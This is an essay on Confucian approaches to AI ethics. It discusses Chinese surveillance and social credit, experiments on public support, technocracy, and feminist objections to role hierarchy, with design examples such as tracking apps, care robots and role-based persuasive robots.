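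In 2019 the researchers surveyed 750 students at three universities in eastern, northern and western China. They randomly assigned each student to a control group or to one of three groups that received different information. One group learned that the system maintains social order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. Another learned that it can punish a citizen for criticising the government, and the third learned about both uses.

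*Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports an experiment in which average support for the system was 7.5 out of 10. Information about repression lowered support by 12%, with a larger drop among students who got their news only from state media. Information about social order did not raise it. The experiment did not test Confucian language, because its messages concerned order and repression rather than harmony or any other Confucian idea.

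The experiment also doesn't show that positive messages have no effect, because these students had already heard the case for order from state media. Of the 646 state media reports the researchers coded, 2.8% were negative and only one contained a sentence about possible political repression. The experiment is good evidence that support depends partly on ignorance of repression, but it can't show whether years of praise helped to create that support. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, people who knew of the system through state media supported it more, though they may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

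Moral justifications seem to increase support for surveillance. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) used a survey experiment to test three justifications from Chinese government documents: that surveillance helps officials care for vulnerable people, protects fairness, and upholds authority. Each raised support, and care had the largest effect, nearly one point on a seven-point scale. Confucians value care for the elderly and respect for authority, but so do many other people, and Guo did not present either value as Confucian.

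Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two online experiments with more than 1,000 people each. They told all participants about the benefits of surveillance, and told some that the state also uses it for mass monitoring, repressing dissidents, or both. Learning about these uses reduced support, especially for the most intrusive measures. Participants largely accepted cameras in public and residential areas, but support for smartphone monitoring fell sharply.

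These experiments make it plausible that an appeal to harmony could win some support, and that this support would weaken once people learned about repression. None of the researchers ran the test needed to confirm this, which would give one group a message that justifies a camera by harmony and another group the same message in neutral words.

### Culture as an excuse

A government can still use harmony to answer critics abroad even if the idea persuades none of its citizens. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Wong describes two ways to use culture to justify violating an ethical value. Someone can claim that the local culture lacks the value, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good.

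According to MERICS, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2018 that people in China cared less about privacy than others and would more readily give it up for convenience, and many people there objected fiercely on social media. In a 2019 survey, over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations in the rollout of facial recognition. That year someone sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for making visitors enter by face scan, and won.

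Wong replies that supporters of a human rights approach to AI have neglected cultural differences and need to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. This is sensible, since a government will find it harder to dismiss a right as foreign if its own citizens defend that right in terms of their own traditions. But somebody has to decide what the culture values, and in China the Party claims that authority. The people who objected to Li had no official part in the decision.

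### The defence that digital control is Legalist

Defenders of Confucianism reply that the surveillance state belongs to Legalism, a different Chinese tradition that sought order through law, reward, punishment and state power. Confucius had already argued against ruling this way in *Analects* 2.3. He says that people ruled by regulations and punishments will avoid trouble but have no sense of shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will feel shame and correct themselves.

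Dellios and Ferguson (2024), in *The Confucian Counsellor*, apply this distinction to AI. They criticise Chinese surveillance as AI "with Legalist characteristics" that artificially "harmonizes" society. They propose a virtual Confucian counsellor to advise on governance, and think it could avoid authoritarian capture. That seems optimistic, because a ruler who disliked its advice could have it retrained.

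Yingjin Xu traces the distinction to ancient China in the Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale*. His model is the Zhou dynasty's well-field system, which divided land into nine equal squares. Peasants farmed the eight outer squares for themselves and worked the central one together for the local lord, who took its harvest as tax and so didn't need any data about the other eight. The Qin empire, founded in 221 BCE, instead standardised measurements, language and even the width of axles, which left families with little they could hide from the government. Xu argues that Confucian officials should resist collecting economic data about people even when the data would help them.

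Social credit fits the Legalist description fairly well, since it works by reward and punishment. Some local governments also shame people on billboards. Shame is important in Analects 2.3 too, but there it develops under the influence of virtue and ritual. Someone who repays a debt to get their name off a billboard is avoiding trouble, which is what Confucius expected of people ruled by punishment.

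The defence works less well for surveillance by neighbours. Guo describes neighbourhood workers in red armbands who visit residents, settle complaints and report on people whom the state considers a threat. Complaints were less likely to grow into unrest in areas with more of these workers, whereas extra cameras had no such effect. Their superiors manage them by Legalist methods, docking points and pay when a complaint turns into collective action. But the workers succeed because they know the residents personally. Yingjin Xu relies on close local ties of this kind to keep order without central data, though local knowledge can also be intrusive.

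The history also creates a problem for this defence. Yingjin Xu himself says that Qin-style government returned under the Han dynasty and flourished under the Song, although both courts honoured Confucianism. He calls their Confucian language camouflage. He may be right, but if rulers have used an ideal as camouflage for so long, its defenders need to explain what would stop the next ruler from doing the same.

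### Rule by the virtuous and able

Some Confucian arguments support strong rule without any help from Legalism. Lan, Zhu and Liu (2021), in *The Rule of Virtue*, defend technocracy, or government by technical experts, against its Western critics. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People are born with the same moral potential but develop it to different degrees.
2. The most virtuous and capable people should make the decisions.
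3. Leaders should therefore be selected through long careers of tests, not elected.
4. These leaders should build systems that improve society morally, and should assess them by whether they contribute to harmony.

Their discussion of the unequal distribution of power draws on earlier work by Wong, who described the liberal democratic ideas behind public participation as "foreign" to the Confucian tradition. An official could use that description as the kind of excuse Wong later warned about.

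Lan and colleagues do not defend mass surveillance. They accept that facial recognition can both humanise and dehumanise a society, and say they don't want technocracy to replace democracy. But under their argument, experts would decide whether a system promotes harmony. A citizen who disagrees is then at a disadvantage, because the experts' power rests on their supposedly better judgement.

Lan and colleagues propose safeguards. Supervisors and peers test candidates for leadership, and some companies ask colleagues and subordinates about an engineer's character before a promotion. They also cite the twentieth-century philosopher Mou Zongsan for the idea that virtuous leaders should restrict themselves and not impose their view of the good on the public. But they concede that peers may give biased assessments to please a supervisor, that political interests may distort promotion at the highest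 levels, and that women and ethnic minorities hold few senior posts.

These concessions matter because everyone doing the checking belongs to the same organisation as the person they check. A Uyghur profiled by police, for example, has no part in the officer's promotion review. Self-restriction depends on the leader's character, so it fails with bad leaders, who most need restricting. Mou went further and argued that Confucian virtue requires constitutional democracy, in which the law binds even good leaders.

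According to Zhu, Bell and Wang argue, as part of their wider theory of just hierarchy, that humans must remain dominant over AI. They think this will require, in the long term, "a strong and capable pro-human organization" that represents the interests of most people. Zhu reads them as calling for more centralised or even authoritarian government.

Losing control of powerful machines is a reasonable worry, but that doesn't mean one organisation should hold all the control. Legislatures, courts, independent inspectors and treaties can also restrain the people who build and run AI. An organisation strong enough to command every advanced system could turn those systems against the public, so it would need more outside scrutiny than an ordinary government. Bell and Wang's wording also resembles the Chinese Communist Party's long-standing claim to represent the fundamental interests of the overwhelming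 majority of the people. According to Zhu, this part of their theory comes mainly from Marxism, which makes it poor evidence about Confucianism.

### Who can dispute a ruler's account of harmony?

The Confucian case for rule by the able does not require mass surveillance, but it gives citizens little protection if their leaders decide that surveillance serves harmony. Citizens need some way to tell a ruler that he has confused harmony with sameness.

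The traditional Confucian check on a ruler is remonstrance, but the ruler can usually dismiss a minister who objects to a policy. To make criticism more secure, the Confucian scholar Huang Zongxi proposed in 1663 that the emperor sit among the students at the imperial college while its head criticised the government's mistakes. Huang thought an emperor should not decide alone what is right. He saw that criticism needs institutional support, though he gave the role of critic to scholars and not to the public.

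Chinese citizens can petition higher authorities about local officials, which is probably the closest thing to remonstrance that most of them have. Yet SCCEI reports that at least ten local governments have written punishments for petitioners and protesters into their social credit rules. These rules are hard to defend on Confucian grounds, since they treat an objection as a sign of untrustworthiness.

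The wildlife park case shows that courts offer some protection, but it was brought against a park, not the government. MERICS describes data rules that restrict companies and leave the government almost free to use personal data for policing. Global Voices adds that China has very few independent groups to check whether companies obey those rules. A free press would also help, since experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Chen and Zhan show that people change their minds when they learn what surveillance is for. Elections would let people outside the elite remove leaders whose idea of harmony they reject, which peer review cannot do.

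A smaller change would be to amend the harmony clause in the AI principles to give people the right to object to a system without penalty and to have someone other than its operator decide the complaint.

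## Role hierarchy and the feminist and egalitarian objections

People can rarely take a complaint to an outside judge at home, and Confucian roles begin in the family. Critics worry that a machine built to help people live their roles will also hold them to roles that treat them unfairly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Confucian role ethics tells designers to build machines that help people fulfil their roles.
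2. Many traditional roles are unequal, and some rank men above women.
3. A machine that helps people fulfil an unfair role helps that role to survive.
4. So Confucian AI ethics entrenches hierarchy.

Bay similarly warns about wider inequities. Defenders mostly admit that the old roles were unfair, but reply that designers can reject or rebuild the bad ones.

### Machines below people, and people below people

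Qin Zhu draws two principles from Bell and Wang's theory of just hierarchy. One treats machines as tools with a lower moral standing than humans. The other judges a machine by whether it helps people meet the obligations of their often unequal roles.

Bell and Wang think the choice is between hierarchies that prop up unjust power and those that serve morally desirable purposes. They reject ranking people by noble birth, race, sex or religious belief. They accept some unequal relations between intimates, between citizens, between states, and between humans and animals or machines. The traditional rank of husband over wife fails their test because it depends on sex.

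Ranking humans above machines has Confucian roots and seems harmless by comparison. Loi (2026) writes in *Are AI Robots Human?* that Confucian theorists often approach robots through an old distinction between humans and things. But the ranking can reverse in practice. Zhu describes a robot for autistic children that has to seem human to do its job. Parents may come to think it knows more than they do and stop checking the child's treatment. He suggests building such robots to fail visibly at some tasks or to require the user's attention.

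Designers can also give a robot a gender through its voice, name and backstory, and a servant robot with a woman's voice may affect what its owner believes about women. *Automating Sexual Injustice* (2026), which concerns sex robots and not Confucianism, reports feminist arguments that a machine designed never to refuse encourages men to expect the same of real women. These arguments are predictions and include no measurements of the effect. Still, a designer loses little by heeding them because, as Zhu says, a house-cleaning robot does not need to seem human.

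### Who looks after the parents?

Bell and Wang illustrate their second principle with two robots. They would support a robot that takes over socially necessary work, so that adult children have more time to care for their parents with love. They would restrict a cute robot that takes over all the caring and convinces the parents that it truly cares, until the parents prefer it to their own children.

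The distinction is reasonable, since the second robot deceives the parents as well as replacing the children. But neither case specifies which family member provides the care. The *Analects for Women*, written by two sisters who served at the Tang court, tells a wife to look after her husband's parents as if they were her own. Ann Pang-White discusses this text in the lead essay of a symposium, Angle, Mattice and colleagues' *How Would Feminist Concerns Fare in the Debate between Confucian Role Ethics ...?* (2023). She argues that filial duty binds sons and daughters equally in principle, but that the custom of assigning women to the home has left them with most of the care of parents, in-laws and children. She offers no figures, so we can't tell from her essay how uneven the division is today.

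Suppose a husband and wife both have jobs, and she looks after his widowed mother in the evenings. They buy a robot that cooks and does the laundry. The wife spends the time she saves talking with her mother-in-law, so the robot passes Bell and Wang's test, though her husband's evenings don't change. If a better robot could do all the care, restricting it would burden her more than him, because she would still be doing the work.

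The test therefore also needs to cover whose hours the robot changes. Pang-White suggests that infant formula should make fathers as competent as mothers at caring for a newborn. A robot that helps to lift and bathe an old woman could do the same for sons. Much would depend on small decisions, such as whether the robot asks each adult child for help in turn or always calls whoever answered last time.

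### The partner with the tracking app

Kathleen Higgins criticised Confucian role ethics in 2018, without discussing AI. She thinks that it idealises the family and that strong pressure to conform could oppress "sexual minorities and others who perform their roles atypically". Zhu adds the example of an app that shows where one's partner is. It may appeal to someone who cares about the partner's safety, but it can also support manipulation and coercion.

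Two husbands might install the same app, which shows each man a map of his wife's location. One wants to know that his wife got home from a night shift, and the other wants to know whom she visits. If asked whether the app helps them fulfil their role, both can answer that a good husband protects his wife, and the second may even believe it. We can judge each man correctly by asking Bell and Wang's question about purpose, but the app's designer can't see either man's purpose.

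The designer can still restrict what the app does. It could require the wife's agreement, share her location for one journey at a time, and let her stop sharing without alerting her husband. These limits would deny a controlling husband his record of her movements and take little from a caring one. Making the tracking mutual would help less, because a man who doesn't mind being watched gives up nothing. A woman whose husband punishes her for switching the app off needs somewhere to go and legal protection, because none of these features protects her from him.

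All these protections depend on the wife's right to refuse, and a designer who relied only on the traditional role of wife would have trouble finding that right.

### Robots that appeal to a role

Higgins's worry about conformity is relevant to robots that use roles to persuade people. In *Confucian Robot Ethics* (2019), Zhu, Williams and Wen describe two ways for a robot instructor to refuse to help with cheating. It can ask "Wouldn't that be cheating?", which appeals to a norm, or "Would a good instructor do that?", which appeals to its role. In early results, the role wording made people think the robot fulfilled its role better, but the researchers found no sign that it made them more reflective. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams argue for robots that combine both kinds of reason.

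Wen, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication*. It consisted of four online experiments with American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. After excluding 51 people for inattention, haste or wildly wrong answers, they had data from 316. Each participant counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in a passage, watched a video of a small humanoid robot, and then repeated the count with a second passage.

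The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three videos. In the control video the robot only thanked them and told them to continue. In the norm video it added that they were obligated to provide high-quality data if they accepted payment. In the role video it told them that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data". The experiments differed in when participants answered a survey about doing paid work well.

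| Experiment | Participants | Timing of the survey | Effect of the role message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Before the first count, and between the video and the second count | None found |
| 2 | 48 | Before the first count, and after the second | More positive attitude to careful work |
| 3 | 108 | After the second count | None found |
| 4 | 105 | Between the video and the second count | Fewer errors |

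The researchers had expected the norm message to work better in such a short encounter, but only the role message had a clear effect. In Experiment 4, the data were about 18 times as likely if the role and control messages differed in their effect on errors as if they did not. The ratio was about 8 for the role message compared with the norm message. In Experiment 2, the ratios for attitudes were about 4 and 5, which is moderate evidence. The messages had no clear effect on the time people spent, their sense of what others expected, or their future intentions. Two of 16 main comparisons showed an effect, and the researchers accept that some findings may be false positives.

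Wen and colleagues suggest that the role message works when people also reflect on their role and put it into practice, as Confucians would expect. The survey in Experiment 4 may have prompted that reflection. But they point out that the survey, like the role message, reminded people that they were being paid, so it may simply have refreshed their memory of what the robot said.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about oppression. The participants had chosen a brief, paid role, and the researchers picked a norm that many crowdworkers already endorse. Nobody played a wife or a daughter-in-law, and the survey had no question about whether the role was fair. The robot spoke for the party with more power, reminding workers of their duty to researchers but never reminding researchers to pay workers properly. Success would mean compliance, but a daughter-in-law who complies may already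 be doing too much. The researchers warn that companies could use persuasive robots to encourage overwork and that governments could use them to win compliance with unjust laws.

An experiment on oppression would use a role that some participants reject. It would measure whether "a good daughter does this" makes them less willing to object than a plain request does.

### Standards from outside the role

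Bell answers the charge that role ethics binds people to bad roles by distinguishing a strong claim from a weak one, as Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) explain in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*. The strong claim, which the philosopher Roger Ames defends, is that people's roles determine what they ought to do. The weak claim is that roles only set limits on it. In 2018 Bell argued for the weak claim because the duties of a role change over time and one person's roles can conflict. He wants moral standards from outside the role, so that fundamental principles such as human rights can override it.

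This reply deals with the controlling husband, but it has the same drawback as in the medication case, because it relies mainly on the outside standard. Christine Swanton makes a similar criticism of Western role ethics, arguing that a community can approve of a role that isn't good.

Peimin Ni defends Ames by denying that role ethics applies fixed standards such as the "three obediences", under which a woman obeyed her father, then her husband, then her son. Ni argues that people work out what is right through particular interactions. This offers little protection when one person dominates the interaction. Ames concedes that role ethics needs "more abstract regulative ideals such as courage and justice".

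Engineers have tried changing the list of roles. In their 2021 paper, Zhu and colleagues admit that the five relationships sometimes "impose sexist hierarchies". They propose a different five for people and robots: owner and owned, adept and novice, supervisor and subordinate, teammates, and friends. None of these depends on sex. But a household robot usually lives with several people and has one owner, and if the husband bought it, the owner-owned relationship favours him.

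Tom Williams and Yifei Zhu (2026), who is not Qin Zhu, go further in a workshop paper. They write that Confucian role ethics has "strict patriarchal origins" and propose a feminist approach to avoid the problem. Of these criticisms, theirs is aimed most directly at Confucian AI ethics, and Williams helped to develop the robots that speak in terms of roles. They present their work as a first step towards a feminist robot ethics, with detailed rules still to come.

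### What superiors owe, and what inferiors may say

Confucian texts also place duties on the person at the top. In *Analects* 12.11 Confucius wants fathers to act as fathers and rulers as rulers. Pang-White infers that an abusive or corrupt parent forfeits some of the honour that goes with the name, so a son or daughter may judge how much filial duty they still owe. She also cites the *Classic of Filial Piety*, where Confucius says that obeying one's father is not enough and that a son must object when his father does wrong.

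The son has a duty to object, but he can't veto his parents' decision. *Analects* 4.18 advises children to remonstrate gently and, if their parents won't listen, to remain respectful and not disobey. In the tracking app case, this advice would let the wife complain but leave the decision to the husband.

Zhu and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that a robot in the role of a friend has a duty to remonstrate with a person who proposes something wrong. The group's proposal for robots that rebuke people is based on the same duty. They add that Mencius thought everyone had an equal potential to become good. If he was right, a robot has as much reason to correct the head of a household as to correct anyone else in it.

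Bell and Wang come close to a principle of mutual deference when they discuss self-driving cars. If a considerate owner's car always gives way and a reckless owner's never does, the considerate owner will feel the unfairness and start to behave worse. They conclude that all cars should defer by default. The same reasoning applies to a family in which one person always gives way, and mutual deference protects wives better than a general assurance that superiors have duties too.

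### Rebuilding the virtues

Pang-White thinks role ethics alone can't free women, because powerful people decide what the roles are. She wants to judge roles by Confucian virtues such as reciprocity and humaneness. Her main example is *zhen*, which later writers took to mean female chastity. The word appears 111 times in the main text of the *Classic of Changes*, where it means being correct and firm, and only five of those passages give advice specifically to women. The *Biographies of Women*, from around the first century BCE, made it a mainly female virtue, and the later cult of chastity led some women to mutilate or kill themselves. Pang-White argues that reciprocity rules out demanding from wives what husbands don't demand of themselves.

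The other contributors support the project but doubt parts of it. Lili Zhang questions whether *zhen* was neutral even in the *Classic of Changes*. Sarah Mattice asks why feminists should keep chastity at all. She also wants Confucians to take account of chosen families, including those that gay and transgender people form when relatives don't support them. Recognizing these families would answer much of Higgins's objection, and a care robot could do so by treating the person a patient names as the patient's family.

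Stephen Angle raises a harder problem, drawn from Subin Lee's dissertation. Lee examined South Korean law and policy on family violence, abortion and women's poverty, and found that they resemble what modern Confucian theorists recommend. In her view, these laws and policies subject women to patriarchal authority in the name of the common good. The resemblance suggests that good intentions about the family can leave women badly protected, though it doesn't show that Confucian ideas produced the policies. Angle answers that law should usually override virtue and ritual when they conflict with it. He admits that Confucians would have to explain how this position is still Confucian, given Confucius's dislike of lawsuits.

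Lebkuecher (2026), in *Confucian relational personhood and oppressed agents*, argues that classical Confucians judged roles against a prior account of human nature and harmony, which gives oppressed people grounds within the tradition for criticising their roles. This is a good reply to the claim that Confucians must accept every role as it stands. It works less well when the person with power also decides what counts as harmony.

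### Does humaneness depend on hierarchy?

With so many changes, the result may no longer be Confucian. An essay on the revival of Confucian virtues in modern education and politics, 3:16 AM's *Why I Think A Confucian And Aristotelian Turn Is Impossible*, turns this worry into a dilemma. It borrows from the philosopher Kit Fine the idea that a thing's essence is what makes it the thing it is. The argument is roughly this:

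1. *Ren* is partly made up of particular practices, including family hierarchy, the authority of teachers, and ritual.
2. If reformers keep those practices, they also keep what was objectionable in them.
3. If reformers remove them, they get a different virtue with the same name.

The dilemma weakens the case of anyone who quietly drops the awkward parts of an ancient virtue. But it proves less than it appears to, because the essay also concedes that the virtues "are not constituted by hierarchy as such" and that what matters is a specific pattern of dependence, recognition and authority. A family could drop the husband's rank over his wife and keep ritual, respect for parents and the authority of a good teacher. The essay does not show that the husband's rank in particular is essential to *ren*, which its argument requires.

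The texts support some flexibility. In *Analects* 12.22, Confucius says that *ren* means loving others. In 9.3 he accepts a cheaper silk cap instead of the linen one that ritual prescribed, but refuses a new way of bowing because he finds it arrogant. He was willing to change a ritual if it kept its purpose. Accepting a silk cap is a much smaller change than accepting equal marriage, however, and patriarchy was not just a later distortion, since Confucius classes women with petty people as hard to deal with in 17.25.

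A tradition can probably change this much and remain the same tradition when the corrections to its practice come from its own ideas, as with Pang-White's use of reciprocity. Angle's appeal to law and Bell's appeal to human rights rely more on ideas from outside Confucianism. This should concern designers less than scholars, since a good rule for tracking apps is no worse for having mixed origins, but it should concern a company that advertises its robot as the bearer of an ancient ethic.

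The revised tradition can still add to the feminist ethics of care. Mattice values its attention to how the family can both form people and seriously harm them. Pang-White notes that the care ethicist Nel Noddings was heavily criticised for treating departure from an abusive relationship as a moral failure. The Confucian idea that a bad parent forfeits the honour of being called a parent gives a reason to step back from such a relationship. Remonstrance adds a duty to speak up before stepping back becomes necessary.

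In the household with the widowed mother, the robot could keep count of who bathes her and who gets up at night, and tell the husband when his wife has done it all for a month, so that she would not have to raise the matter herself. But the count would also be a record of the wife's movements around the house, so she should decide whether the robot keeps it.
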